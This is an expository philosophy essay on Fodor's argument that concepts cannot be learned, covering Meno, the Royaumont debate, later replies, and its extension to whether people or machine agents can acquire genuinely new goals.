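# Fodor's puzzle of concept learning and whether a goal can be genuinely new

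## What concepts and goals are, and what "new" could mean

Fodor's puzzle of concept learning is a problem in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), an American philosopher, argued that someone who learns by testing hypotheses cannot learn a concept they could not already represent, because the correct hypothesis would have to contain it. On his view, what we call learning a new concept is choosing among concepts the learner already had. Fodor's argument was about concepts, but an agent has to represent its goals too, which raises a parallel question. Can a child, an adult or a machine acquire a genuinely new goal, or only pick one from a range fixed in advance?

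Andrási and Király (2023), in *The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn't Step on Them*, report that a preschooler in a psychology laboratory declared that the red spots on a rug were now lava and that nobody should step on them. They treat the remark as typical of children, who constantly set up rules that apply only in one place, for a limited time and to whoever is playing. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, give other examples, such as crossing the dining room without touching the floor.

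Nobody in the room was trying to keep off the red spots until the child announced the lava rule, so the child seems to have invented a goal. Yet the child already knew what red is, what a spot is, that lava is bad for feet, and how to avoid stepping on things. Anyone who can think all that can combine the pieces into the lava rule, so we could also say the child picked one rule out of the enormous number that the pieces allow. Whether the two descriptions conflict depends on what counts as having a concept or a goal, and on what "new" means.

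### Concepts and what a thinker can build from them

Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts. This is fairly uncontroversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), but philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. Some identify concepts with abilities, so that having the concept CAT (concepts are conventionally written in capitals) is being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. Others take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings of words. Most cognitive scientists, and Fodor with them, take concepts to be mental representations, something like words in an inner language. On this view, a concept lets a thinker think of something as such and such. Someone with the concept DOG can think of the animal on the sofa as a dog, not merely as something brown and warm.

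If concepts are abstract objects, then presumably no concept is ever new, and only a person's grasp of it can be. Those who think concepts are mental representations can say something similar by distinguishing a type of representation from its instances. A concept that nobody has acquired is then a type with no instance yet in any mind. On either view, "new" has to mean new to a particular thinker.

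Many concepts are complex, meaning that they have other concepts as parts. PURPLE ACCORDION, for example, consists of PURPLE and ACCORDION. A primitive concept has no such parts, and RED is a common candidate. Concepts expressed by a single word are the hard cases. BACHELOR seems to consist of UNMARRIED and MAN, but there is no agreed breakdown of BIRD or WALK. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, also call a concept primitive for a particular thinker if that thinker does not define it using other concepts, so the same concept could be primitive for one person and complex for another.

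Hypothesis testing means proposing candidate answers and keeping those that the evidence supports. In the classic laboratory version, an experimenter shows people some objects and tells them which ones are "daxes". For example, a small blue square and a large red circle are daxes, but a large blue circle is not. The hypothesis SMALL fails because the red circle is a dax but isn't small, and RED fails because the blue square is a dax but isn't red. SMALL OR RED fits all three objects, so the learner keeps it until a new object contradicts it.

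The learner built SMALL OR RED from SMALL, RED and the operator OR. The compositional closure of a stock of primitives is everything a thinker could build from them by the permitted rules of combination. Rule and Piantadosi take an example from a model of word learning, in which a child can build LIFT from CAUSE, GO and UP, since to lift something is to cause it to go up.

One can count the closure of a small enough system. Suppose a learner has only the features SMALL and RED, each either present or absent, and can combine them with AND, OR and NOT. Objects then come in four kinds (small and red, small and not red, and so on), and a concept picks out some set of these kinds. There are 2^4 = 16 such sets, so the learner can only ever sort objects in 16 ways. With n features the number is 2^(2^n), which exceeds four billion for five features. Even so, no combination of these features, however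 long, yields the relation TALLER THAN.

Expressive power is the range of things a system of representation can express in principle. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate it with the programming language Python. A programmer can write useful new functions for years without enabling Python to express anything it could not express before. They distinguish this theoretical power from what a mind with limited memory and time can do in practice. They think people probably have no theoretical power left to gain, but that learning very likely changes what they can do in practice.

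### What it takes to have a goal

The psychologists Elliot and Fryer define a goal as a representation of something in the future that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on machines that set themselves tasks, adopts this definition and adds that the agent must be able to measure its progress. It formally defines a goal as a pair g = (z, R), where z is a compact code for the goal and R is a function that scores how far the agent has achieved it. For the lava game, z might encode "reach the door without touching red", and R might give 1 for a successful crossing and 0 for any other. A goal is therefore an outcome or standard that an agent represents, pursues and can use to judge its success.

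R is a reward function, a rule that scores states or behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function usually scores one step at a time, taking the current state, the action and the resulting state and returning a number. A reward function can also score a whole stretch of behaviour, as in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), which models people's made-up games as small scoring programs.

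An agent's goal space is the set of goals that it could represent and select. In the standard multi-goal set-up, engineers fix this set beforehand and supply the reward functions. An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") sets its own goals, but it doesn't necessarily determine its goal space. For example, a robot arm might choose a new point in the air each morning and practise reaching it. The arm sets its own goals, but it can only choose points in the air.

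An agent that has a goal in the full sense represents the goal, can tell when it is met, has adopted it, and values it for its own sake. An agent can meet some of these conditions without the others.

Representing a goal requires only being able to think of the outcome. Rule and Piantadosi describe fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which contestants cross a canal by jumping onto a pole and climbing it as it tips towards the far bank. Whoever lands furthest away wins. Anyone who understands this description can represent the goal of winning at fierljeppen, though hardly anyone will adopt it.

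Being able to tell when a goal is met is a separate ability from having the goal. In the transcript of the Cognitive Science Society symposium *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), Fodor complained that psychologists confuse having a concept with being able to sort things by it. He said that people can think about things they are unable to sort, although they must be able to think about things in order to sort them. He was not discussing goals, but his first point also applies to them. A collector can set out to own a genuine Vermeer without knowing how to tell one from a good forgery. Conversely, there can be a definite measure of success outside the agent. As Colas and colleagues point out, a traditional reinforcement learner receives a reward for each step but has no access to the function that produces the rewards. At least at the start of training, it would be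 more natural to attribute the goal to the engineer than to the machine.

Adopting a goal means committing to it, so that it guides what one does. Valuing it for its own sake means caring about the outcome apart from anything it leads to. A girl who practises the cello because her parents insist has adopted the goal of playing well, and she may or may not come to care about it for its own sake. The child on the rug has certainly adopted the goal of keeping off the red spots, but is much less likely to care about the spots themselves. Chu and Schulz describe play as taking on unnecessary costs for arbitrary rewards, and an arbitrary reward is presumably one that nobody would want outside the game.

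Elliot and Fryer's definition covers representation and commitment, and Colas and colleagues add the measure of success. Neither definition requires the agent to value the goal for its own sake. The phrase "intrinsically motivated" in the survey's title can mislead, because it describes agents that are rewarded for achieving whatever goals they generate themselves. This motivation is closer to a taste for setting and solving problems than to caring about a particular outcome.

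### Four senses of "new"

A goal or a concept can be new to an agent in at least four ways.

- It is newly formed if the agent had never formed it before, for whatever reason. The lava rule is new in this sense: the child had all the parts but had not yet put them together.
- It is newly reachable if it used to be beyond the agent's resources, such as memory, time or skill, although the agent's primitives allowed it in principle. A beginner who knows every rule of chess cannot yet aim to leave the opponent with a weak pawn twenty moves from now. A strong player can, and the rules are the same.
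- It is newly expressible if it lay outside the agent's compositional closure, so that no combination of what the agent had would have expressed it. If the learner with only SMALL and RED somehow acquired TALLER THAN, the goal of lining people up by height would be new in this sense.
- It is newly valued if the agent comes to care about it for its own sake, however long the agent has been able to think of it.

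We can use Rule and Piantadosi's work to distinguish what an agent has formed, what it can reach and what it can express. They don't discuss valuing because their subject is concepts. Adding valuing to this list, and applying the list to goals, goes beyond their arguments.

Anything newly expressible is also newly formed, since the agent could not have formed it earlier. The reverse does not hold, and most of what people call new ideas are probably only newly formed. Being newly reachable lies between the two. The learner with five features has over four billion concepts in its closure, and forming one every second for a lifetime would leave nearly half of them unformed. The learner could express all of them from the start, but knowing this is not very informative.

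A person can come to value something without becoming able to represent anything new. A man may understand perfectly well for forty years what it would be to live honestly, and only then start to care about it. Fodor's argument alone doesn't rule out this kind of change, because it mainly targets the claim that learning can make something newly expressible.

### From Meno to Royaumont

A related puzzle appears in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* dates to about 385 BCE. After Socrates and Meno fail to say what virtue is, Socrates proposes that they look for the answer together. Meno asks how Socrates can search for something when he does not know at all what it is, what he will propose as a candidate, and how he would recognise the right answer. Socrates turns this into a dilemma: nobody can search for what they know, since they already know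 it, or for what they do not know, since they do not know what to search for. He replies that all learning is recollection, in which the soul recovers what it already had. *Innateness*, a handbook chapter, calls this the earliest and most famous argument for innate concepts.

Writers on education often compare Meno's paradox with Fodor's argument, as Epoché Magazine's *Merleau-Ponty, Education and the Meno Paradox* does. How similar they are depends on how one reads Meno. On an influential interpretation by Gail Fine and Terence Irwin, Meno imagines an inquirer whose mind is blank about the object of the search. This inquirer resembles Fodor's learner, who lacks the concept needed to state the hypothesis. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, rejects this interpretation, noting that Meno has already offered three definitions of virtue and could keep proposing others, such as putting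 on a hat. On Ebrey's reading, Meno has only luck to lead him to a correct definition and no way to recognise one. Ebrey contrasts looking for lost keys, which is easy enough because one knows what keys are, with looking for "my nephew's favourite thing to play with" when one knows nothing more about it. If Ebrey is right, Meno's problem is how to recognise a correct answer, whereas Fodor's is how to represent a candidate answer at all. Meno's problem could therefore arise even for a thinker with unlimited expressive power.

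Fodor put his version to an audience of biologists, psychologists and philosophers in October 1975, at a debate between the psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky at Royaumont, north of Paris. Piattelli Palmarini (2019), who organised the meeting, looks back on it in *Reflections on Piaget*. Piaget held that children inherit only the general functioning of intelligence and construct everything else in stages by acting on objects, with each stage containing the one before it and adding to it. Multiplication, for example, develops from repeated addition. Chomsky held that a genetically determined language faculty narrowly limits the grammars a child will consider. He said, for example, that children never try the simplest rule for turning "The man who is here is tall" into a question, which would be to move the first "is" to the front and produce "Is the man who here is tall?"

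Piaget's example raises the difficulty that Fodor pressed. If a child can already represent "do this so many times", then multiplication lay within the closure of what the child had, and constructing it added no expressive power. If the child cannot, we still have to explain where the idea of repetition came from. Logic has an exact counterpart. Multiplication cannot be defined from addition alone in the standard first-order language of arithmetic, but it can be once the language allows definitions by recursion.

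Fodor's paper was titled "Fixation of Belief and Concept Acquisition". In *Language and Learning*, the published proceedings, Piattelli-Palmarini put it in a chapter on the impossibility of acquiring "more powerful" structures. *Nativism, rationalism and empiricism* (2014), a blog post on the debate, quotes Fodor's picture of the organism as "a closed system proposing hypotheses to the world". In this picture, the organism supplies all the hypotheses, and the world only determines which ones are accepted.

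Seymour Papert, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who worked with Piaget's group, answered with the example of a perceptron, an early learning device. It had an artificial retina, and each of its parts responded to only a small patch of the image. But the whole device could tell whether a figure was all in one piece by adding up the angles through which the outlines turned. One blob gives one full turn and two blobs give two, as long as there are no holes. Nothing in the wiring corresponded to the concept CONNECTED. Papert concluded that the machine had built the concept from strictly local measurements, and that the concept was neither innate in the machine nor learned by it.

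Chomsky and Fodor replied that the machine had the concept CONNECTED from the start, because it could not fail to apply it correctly, and that it took a clever mathematician to notice this. Both sides agreed about what the machine did and that CONNECTED can be defined by angles and their sums. They disagreed over whether a system already has a concept that lies unnoticed in its closure. Thirty years later, Fodor said that nothing can sort what it cannot think about. If so, the perceptron was thinking about connectedness, which is a strong claim to make about a device that adds up angles.

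## Fodor's argument that concepts cannot be learned

Fodor argued against concept learning in three works and reached a different conclusion in each. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he concluded that learning cannot increase a mind's expressive power. In a long 1981 essay, he concluded that nearly all the concepts we have single words for are innate. In *LOT 2* (2008), he concluded that nobody ever learns a concept, not even one plainly built from parts, such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR.

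All three arguments assume that learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it. Fodor's reason was that learning is more than coming to have a concept. A blow to the head, a pill or brain surgery might conceivably give someone a new concept. In an example from Rule and Piantadosi, a quirk of the brain gives people the concept SATURN the first time they see a swan. We wouldn't call that learning, because a swan is no evidence about Saturn. If a child learns COW from cows, the cows must provide evidence about what COW applies to. Fodor thought hypothesis testing was the only account of how anyone gets from particular observations to a general conclusion.

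The developmental psychologist Jean Mandler challenged this assumption at the 2005 Cognitive Science Society symposium. She proposed that babies form their first concepts by redescribing what they see in a small inborn vocabulary of primitives such as path, container and contact. Later they split broad concepts such as ANIMAL into narrower ones such as DOG. Fodor replied that a child who divides animals into those that bark and those that don't is testing a hypothesis, and needs the concept BARKS to frame it. Mandler was willing to debate whether the splitting involves hypothesis testing, but she denied that the first redescriptions do. She may well be right about babies, but her account starts with some fifteen to thirty inborn primitives and doesn't explain how a child could acquire another.

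### 1975: learning adds no expressive power

The argument of *The Language of Thought* goes roughly like this:

1. To learn a concept is to test hypotheses about what it applies to and to accept the right one.
2. The learner has to frame the right hypothesis using concepts they already have.
3. If the new concept is a combination of those concepts, the learner could express it all along.
4. If the new concept is primitive, no combination of the learner's concepts expresses it, so the learner cannot frame the right hypothesis.
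5. So nobody can increase their expressive power by learning.

Fodor's argument applies however much evidence the learner gets. A learner whose only concepts are SMALL and RED could watch people line up by height all day and never frame the hypothesis that each is taller than the next. Chomsky's case for an inborn language faculty, by contrast, rests largely on how little evidence children have, and it would be weaker if they had better evidence.

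In *Fodor on Concepts and Language*, Amini (2023) states the conclusion in terms of languages: nobody can learn a language unless each of its predicates picks out the same set of things as some predicate in their existing system. A child who learns English must therefore already have an inner language that is at least as expressive.

This is less extreme than it may seem, because the argument would still be sound if a child started with a few dozen primitives and built every other concept from them. Fodor left it unclear whether building a complex concept counts as learning one. Rule and Piantadosi point to a passage in which he seems to allow that it does, but then puts "concept learning" in the ironic quotation marks he kept for cases that he thought were not concept learning at all.

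### The argument in numbers

Suppose the learner who is working out what "dax" means starts by giving RED a probability of 0.5, SMALL 0.3, SMALL OR RED 0.2 and STRIPED 0. Under Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis h by the probability of the observation d if h were true, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

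To keep things simple, suppose the teacher never mislabels anything. Then P(d | h) is 1 if the hypothesis fits the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The teacher holds up a large red circle and says it is a dax. This rules out SMALL, but RED and SMALL OR RED both fit. Their probabilities, 0.5 and 0.2, add up to 0.7, so dividing each by 0.7 raises RED to about 0.71 and SMALL OR RED to about 0.29. Then the teacher says that a small blue square is also a dax. This rules out RED, leaving only SMALL OR RED.

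| Hypothesis | At the start | After the large red dax | After the small blue dax |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| SMALL | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| SMALL OR RED | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1 |
| STRIPED | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of STRIPED would stay at 0 even if every dax had stripes, because zero times anything is zero. If the next dax were large, blue and striped, no hypothesis with a positive probability would fit it. The denominator in Bayes' rule would then be 0, so the rule would give no answer.

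Rule and Piantadosi make the general point that updating changes the scores of the hypotheses but never which hypotheses have a score. This is why Fodor called the process belief fixation. The learner ends up certain that "dax" means SMALL OR RED, but that hypothesis already had a score of 0.2 before the teacher said anything.

The zero for STRIPED could describe two different learners. The first understands stripes but is certain that daxes have nothing to do with them. This learner is merely dogmatic, and a more cautious one would give STRIPED some small probability. Only the second learner has Fodor's problem, because they cannot think about stripes at all and so have no hypothesis to give a probability to.

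The probability of 0.2 for SMALL OR RED also doesn't show that the learner had already thought of that hypothesis. In many computer models, the program has only a procedure for generating hypotheses, which determines how probable each one is. The program writes out just the few hypotheses it tries, so a hypothesis can have a positive probability even if no one has ever formed it.

### 1981: most word-sized concepts are primitive

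By 1981 Fodor had concluded that people could learn complex concepts. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, explain why this is reasonable. Someone learning GREEN OR SQUARE can collect the evidence without having that concept, by noticing that one card is green and another is square. The learner can then put the concept together while testing it. Fodor suggested that the mind might at first hold such a concept only as a hypothesis, which memory, perception and general reasoning could not use until the evidence supported it. This change in access would be a real difference between the learner before and after learning.

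But a concept has to have parts for any of this to work. Fodor's argument, slightly condensed from the version that Laurence and Margolis give, is:

1. Miracles and futuristic science aside, every concept is either learned or innate.
2. People can learn concepts only by testing hypotheses.
3. They can learn a concept in this way only if it has parts.
4. Lexical concepts, those that a single word expresses, have no parts.
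5. So lexical concepts are innate.

The claim that lexical concepts have no parts is empirical, and Fodor defended it by giving counterexamples to successive definitions of the verb "paint". The first definition is "to cover with paint", but a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders hasn't painted them. Requiring a person to do the covering isn't enough, because someone who kicks over a bucket and covers their new shoes hasn't painted the shoes. Requiring the person to do it intentionally also fails, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. The definition still fails if covering the surface has to be the main intention, because each time Michelangelo dipped his brush, he mainly intended to cover its tip with paint, and he wasn't painting the brush.

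Laurence and Margolis wonder whether the last example is fair, since "he painted his brush" may be odd to say but not false. Still, few everyday concepts can be defined, and Cain, in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, calls BACHELOR atypical because it can be.

Many psychologists think that lexical concepts have a looser structure, whose parts describe what a concept's instances are typically like. Fodor objected that these descriptions, called prototypes, do not combine the way concepts do. A typical pet is a dog or a cat and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish. We also easily understand the phrase "grandmother most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists", though there is presumably no typical grandmother of this kind.

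If lexical concepts have no parts, a great many concepts are innate. Laurence and Margolis put an adult's vocabulary at 60,000 words or more, and Fodor put the Oxford English Dictionary at about half a million. Words that nobody has coined yet would add to the total. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have foreseen carburettors. This is a good reason to suspect that something is wrong with the argument, but it doesn't show which premise is false. Fodor himself wrote, "I don't expect you to be convinced," and added, "I am not convinced myself."

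Linguists and psychologists have mostly attacked the claim that lexical concepts have no parts. Even if they are right, they have only shortened the list of innate concepts. As Laurence and Margolis point out, someone who replies that CARBURETTOR does have parts has more or less conceded that all learning consists in combining primitives the learner already had. Denying that learning requires hypothesis testing doesn't help much either. People can form WINGED HORSE by imagining one, without testing a hypothesis, but they still need WINGED and HORSE. Fodor could drop hypothesis testing from his argument and say that every concept is either innate or built from innate ones.

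### 2008: not even complex concepts

Fodor later decided that he had been too cautious, and that it didn't matter whether concepts had parts. He gave the new argument to the Cognitive Science Society in 2005, three years before *LOT 2* appeared:

1. Learning a concept, if there is such a thing, is forming and confirming a hypothesis.
2. Anyone who can think about being C has the concept C.
3. To form the hypothesis that a concept expresses the property of being C, one has to think about being C.
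4. So nobody can learn a concept that they don't already have.

Fodor applied this to the concept BACHELOR, assuming for the sake of argument that it means UNMARRIED MAN. To learn the concept, someone has to confirm that it applies to unmarried men. That requires being able to think about unmarried men, and anyone who can do that already has BACHELOR. In *LOT 2* he made the same point about GREEN OR TRIANGULAR and wrote that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused".

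The argument is old as applied to primitive concepts. Fodor said that empiricists since Locke had taken it as obvious that nobody learns them. The *LOT 2* review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes an older complaint that forming a concept by abstraction is like using one's spectacles to look for them. Extending the argument to complex concepts was new, and it depends on the claim that being able to think about something is enough for having the concept of it. Fodor (2004) called this sort of view Cartesian, in contrast to views on which having a concept means being able to tell one kind of thing from another.

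In 1981 Fodor allowed that a learner might use a concept in a hypothesis without yet having it for general purposes. By 2008 he held that using it in a hypothesis was enough to have it. This change makes his conclusion sound much stronger, but for complex concepts it adds no new limit on what anyone can come to think. A child who has UNMARRIED and MAN can still think about unmarried men for the first time and find out that there is a word for them. Fodor agreed that this happens and denied only that it amounts to getting a new concept. His argument about primitive concepts was the same in 2008 as in 1975.

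### How to acquire a concept without learning it

Fodor told the Cognitive Science Society that if concepts aren't learned, it doesn't follow that they are innate. He compared acquiring a concept with imprinting in animals. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees. The sight of its mother causes the attachment without being evidence that she is its mother, and a gosling that sees a man in boots first may become just as attached to him. Fodor used the term "triggering" for the similar process in which an experience makes a concept available without giving the learner any evidence for it.

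Fodor's 1981 account already included triggering, but this did little to make its conclusion less extreme. An animal's biology determined which primitive concepts it could ever have and which experiences would trigger them, and Fodor was content to call such concepts innate. Many philosophers agreed that people don't get their concepts by confirming definitions but doubted that they get them by triggering. Sterelny says in *Fodor's nativism* that the experiences that lead to a concept are not arbitrary, and that the mind processes them rather than just switching on something that was already there.

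Fodor saw that if doorknobs only trigger the concept DOORKNOB, it is hard to explain why people get it from doorknobs and not from giraffes. This would be easy to explain if doorknobs were evidence about what the concept applies to. In 1998 he answered that being a doorknob partly consists in being the kind of thing that gives minds like ours the concept DOORKNOB. In 2008 he added that acquisition has two stages. The learner first forms a stereotype, a statistical summary of what doorknobs tend to be like. Then the brain "locks" a concept onto the property of being a doorknob, so that doorknobs reliably bring the concept to mind. The learner doesn't infer the concept from the stereotype. Fodor called this step "a kind of thing that our sort of brain tissue just does". He suggested thinking of the possible concepts as attractors, like hollows in a landscape, where a stereotype that lands near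 enough to a hollow rolls into it.

This account would let people acquire primitives that they could not express before, though this would not count as learning. Fodor ruled out one way for expressive power to grow, namely through evidence and reasoning.

In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) reply that Fodor cannot both hold that people learn stereotypes and keep his argument that they cannot learn concepts. If people learn stereotypes by testing hypotheses, they must already have the right stereotype to test, so by Fodor's own reasoning they cannot learn it. If they learn stereotypes in some other way, then learning doesn't require hypothesis testing, and perhaps people learn concepts in that other way too.

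Fodor could answer that the learner only comes to believe that doorknobs tend to be round and to turn. This is belief fixation, which requires no new concepts. I think this answer removes the contradiction, but it leaves the locking unexplained.

Culture is a further difficulty. Margolis and Laurence point out that surfers have concepts for many kinds of wave that other people on the same beach lack. People in different cultures largely agree on the best examples of the basic colours but draw the boundaries between colours in different places. Catholics acquire PURGATORY from sermons and books, without encountering an instance of it. A brain process that takes in only a stereotype would have to produce different colour concepts from much the same stereotype. It is hard to see how it could do so unless the learner's understanding of other people plays a part, and that would make the explanation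 psychological again.

### The dancer who works it out first

Margolis and Laurence also deny that testing a hypothesis about a complex concept is circular. They imagine a woman who is taking a course in Scottish country dancing and misses the class on a dance called Maxwell's Rant. The dance has eight parts, including two sets of reels, a half figure of eight and a final turn with right hands. At the next class she watches from the side and tries to describe the sequence to herself. She gets some of it wrong, watches again and corrects it, until she has everything except one move. Watching once more, she realises that the dancers cast up just before the final turn.

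At that moment she knows what is missing and is confident that nothing else is. She puts all eight parts together in a single thought only afterwards. She therefore has all her evidence for the final concept before she forms it, and she never uses the concept to test itself. Margolis and Laurence say that the same could happen with a recipe, a knot or a chess strategy. If they are right, it cannot be true a priori that hypothesis testing is circular, since one counterexample would refute such a claim.

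A less confident dancer would form the whole sequence and then watch again to check it. Margolis and Laurence think that she too learns the concept, and they offer several ways to describe the case, any of which would do. We could say that she learned the concept when she first put it together, because she did so in response to what she saw, and that she later learned that it fits the dance. Or we could say that the learning took a while and included both forming the concept and confirming it.

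They also compare her with a man in one of Donald Davidson's examples, who poisons a water supply, and a traveller later dies. On Davidson's view, the killing is the same event as pouring the poison, although the pouring counts as a killing only because the traveller later dies. Similarly, forming the concept might count as learning it because the dancer goes on to confirm it. This version is the least natural of the three, but Margolis and Laurence don't need it.

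Fodor can answer that, on his premise, anyone who *can* think about being C has the concept C. The dancer already had concepts of all the moves and of one thing following another, so she could have thought of the whole sequence before the class began. Margolis and Laurence have shown that she hadn't formed the concept, but Fodor never said she had. The philosopher Georges Rey defends Fodor in a similar way. Fodor could also say that once she thinks "what I had before, with casting up added before the last turn", she has already described the complete dance, though indirectly.

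I find it hard to say the dancer had the concept of Maxwell's Rant all along, and most people would probably say she learned it. But everyone agrees on what she could and couldn't do at each point, so the dispute is about what "having a concept" should mean.

The same is true of the cases in which Margolis and Laurence find learning without hypothesis testing. Someone who has only ever seen white swans sees a black one and forms BLACK SWAN on the spot. A student hears a definition of a valid argument and understands it. Neither tests a hypothesis, and neither case is much like a blow to the head, because perception and language exist to pick up this sort of information. So Fodor was wrong to suppose that whatever isn't hypothesis testing must be brute causation. But the observer already had BLACK and SWAN, and the student had every concept in the definition.

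The dancer, too, had a concept for every move. If she had been unable to represent one of the moves in any terms, watching the class again would not have shown her how to add it to the sequence. Margolis and Laurence have a separate account of primitive concepts, in which the learner does not build the new concept out of old ones.

### Thinking something by luck

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, accepts nearly all of Fodor's argument. He agrees that concept learning would have to be hypothesis testing, that the learner has to consider a hypothesis containing the new concept, and that anyone able to think about being C has the concept C. But he points out that Fodor also needs an unstated assumption, because Fodor moves from the fact that the learner thinks a certain thought to the claim that the learner was already able to think it.

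This usually seems safe, since doing something is normally good evidence of being able to do it. But Deigan describes a student, Cindy, who draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls and gets number 58. She drew the 58-ball without having the ability to draw it. Similarly, a terrible golfer whose shot bounces off a tree and into the hole doesn't have the ability to hit a hole-in-one. If someone could think a thought by luck, they might consider a hypothesis about being C without yet being able to think about being C, and so without having the concept.

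Deigan argues that this may be how people often learn. The number of possible hypotheses is far too large for anyone to go through them all, so many cognitive scientists think that the mind samples them at random. He takes as his example a model by Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum of how children learn about magnets. The model works as follows:

1. A set of rules, each with its own probability, generates a theory at random. A theory consists of laws about which kinds of object attract which.
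2. The program replaces a randomly chosen part of the theory with a newly generated part.
3. If the new theory makes the observations more probable, the program keeps it. If not, the program may still keep it, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is.
4. The program repeats these changes many times and becomes less and less willing to accept a worse theory, so that it eventually settles on one.

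Suppose a child divides everything into magnets, which attract each other, and non-magnets, which do nothing. This theory doesn't fit a paper clip, which sticks to a magnet but not to other paper clips. One of the random changes adds a third kind of thing, which magnets attract but which doesn't attract others of its kind. The new theory fits the observations better, so the child keeps it and can use MAGNETIC from then on. On Deigan's view, the child first thought of something as magnetic by luck, as Cindy drew the 58-ball, and could do so reliably only after the evidence supported the theory. The child kept the hypothesis because of the evidence, so Deigan thinks the process is rational enough to count as learning.

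Ullman and colleagues concede that, in a sense, such a learner must have all the concepts "already accessible" at the start. Deigan thinks they concede too much. The child makes up each theory as needed rather than finding it already in the mind, whereas the 58-ball was in the bag before Cindy drew it. Similarly, someone can have the rules of chess without representing every legal sequence of moves. Being able to produce some theory or other also doesn't imply being able to produce any particular one, just as Cindy can draw a ball but cannot draw the 58-ball at will.

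Testing the theory is harder to attribute to luck, because the child has to work out what the theory predicts and compare this with what happened, which looks like a systematic use of MAGNETIC. Deigan answers with another golf example. A bad golfer whose ball lands by luck a foot from the hole can easily tap it in and finish one under par, but we still wouldn't say he is able to play the hole in one under par. I am less sure about this comparison. The golfer has to start again from the tee next time, whereas a child who has just been reasoning about magnetic things might well be able to think about them again a minute later, whatever the evidence showed. Deigan accepts that some learners could be like this and says it is an empirical question whether we are.

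Fodor's best answer is probably to clarify what he means by "able". The chance that a given English speaker will come up with a particular twenty-word sentence they have never heard is much smaller than one in 10,000 on any given day, yet we don't conclude that they are unable to think what it expresses. They would understand the sentence at once if someone else said it. Likewise, the child would presumably have understood if someone had told them that some things stick to magnets but not to each other, whereas telling Cindy which ball to draw would not have helped her. Deigan admits he cannot rule out a technical sense of "able" that would rescue Fodor's argument, though he doubts that so weak an ability would matter much to a theory of concepts.

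Even if Deigan is right about ability, a learner who samples at random can only draw what the rules can generate. The rules in the magnet model allow new predicates, and the laws of a theory specify how each new predicate relates to the others. If these laws completely determine what the predicate means, so that magnetic things are just those that magnets attract and that don't attract each other, then MAGNETIC is a complex concept that the child could have expressed from the start. If the laws don't completely determine the meaning, the child has a new primitive, and something besides the sampling must explain how the new symbol got its meaning.

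## The same argument applied to goals

Fodor wrote about concepts. Applying his argument to goals is an extension of it, though he supplied most of the materials. In the first chapter of *The Language of Thought*, before he turns to concept learning, Fodor describes how an agent decides what to do. The agent believes that certain options are open to it, predicts the probable consequences of each, ranks those consequences by preference, and then chooses an option in the light of the ranking and the probabilities. Fodor leaves open how the agent trades off preference against probability. The most familiar way of filling this in is to say that in situation S the agent chooses the option B with the highest value of

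Σ P(C | B, S) U(C)

where the sum runs over the possible consequences C, and U(C) measures how much the agent wants C. Fodor admits that people often act without going through anything like this. But when they do choose in this way, they need some means of representing the options, the consequences and the ranking. Goals are among these outcomes, so on this model an agent can aim only at what it can represent.

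Fodor thought that beliefs and goals draw on the same stock of mental representations. If they drew on separate stocks, we could infer nothing about what someone can want from a limit on what they can believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on his view, believing something and intending it are two relations to the same kind of mental sentence. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Angie might believe that David stole a candy bar or merely hope that he did. Her representation of the theft is the same in both cases, but her relation to it differs.

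### The argument in four steps

1. To choose a goal, an agent has to represent it as a candidate.
2. An agent can represent only what it can build from its primitives by its rules of combination.
3. Choosing changes which candidate the agent pursues. It does not add any primitives or rules.
4. So every goal that an agent chooses already lay within its compositional closure.

The first step is easier to defend for goals than for concepts. A child learning DOG has dogs to learn from, but a child who wants a treehouse that nobody has built has only the thought of it. Fodor used this point against behaviourists, who tried to explain all action as a response to the environment. Only actual states of affairs can cause anything, so a merely possible treehouse can't affect what the child does, but the child's representation of it can.

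The philosopher Daniel Dennett described what looks like a counterexample. A designer of chess programs said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program represented that aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied by distinguishing a system's representations from the rules it follows in using them. The program represents positions on the board, and the early queen moves result from how it handles those positions. This seems right, but it limits the argument to goals that an agent represents. A system could develop a new tendency like this without choosing it, and the four steps would not apply.

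The argument is strong because it assumes little. It doesn't require concepts to be innate, choosing to involve hypothesis testing, or the agent to have an explicit list of goals. The closure can also be infinite. A traffic light has only three signals, but a system that can combine its symbols without limit can always produce a new combination. Fodor insisted that minds are like this, because people can work out their options in situations unlike any they have met. An agent could therefore invent goals all its life without contradicting the argument.

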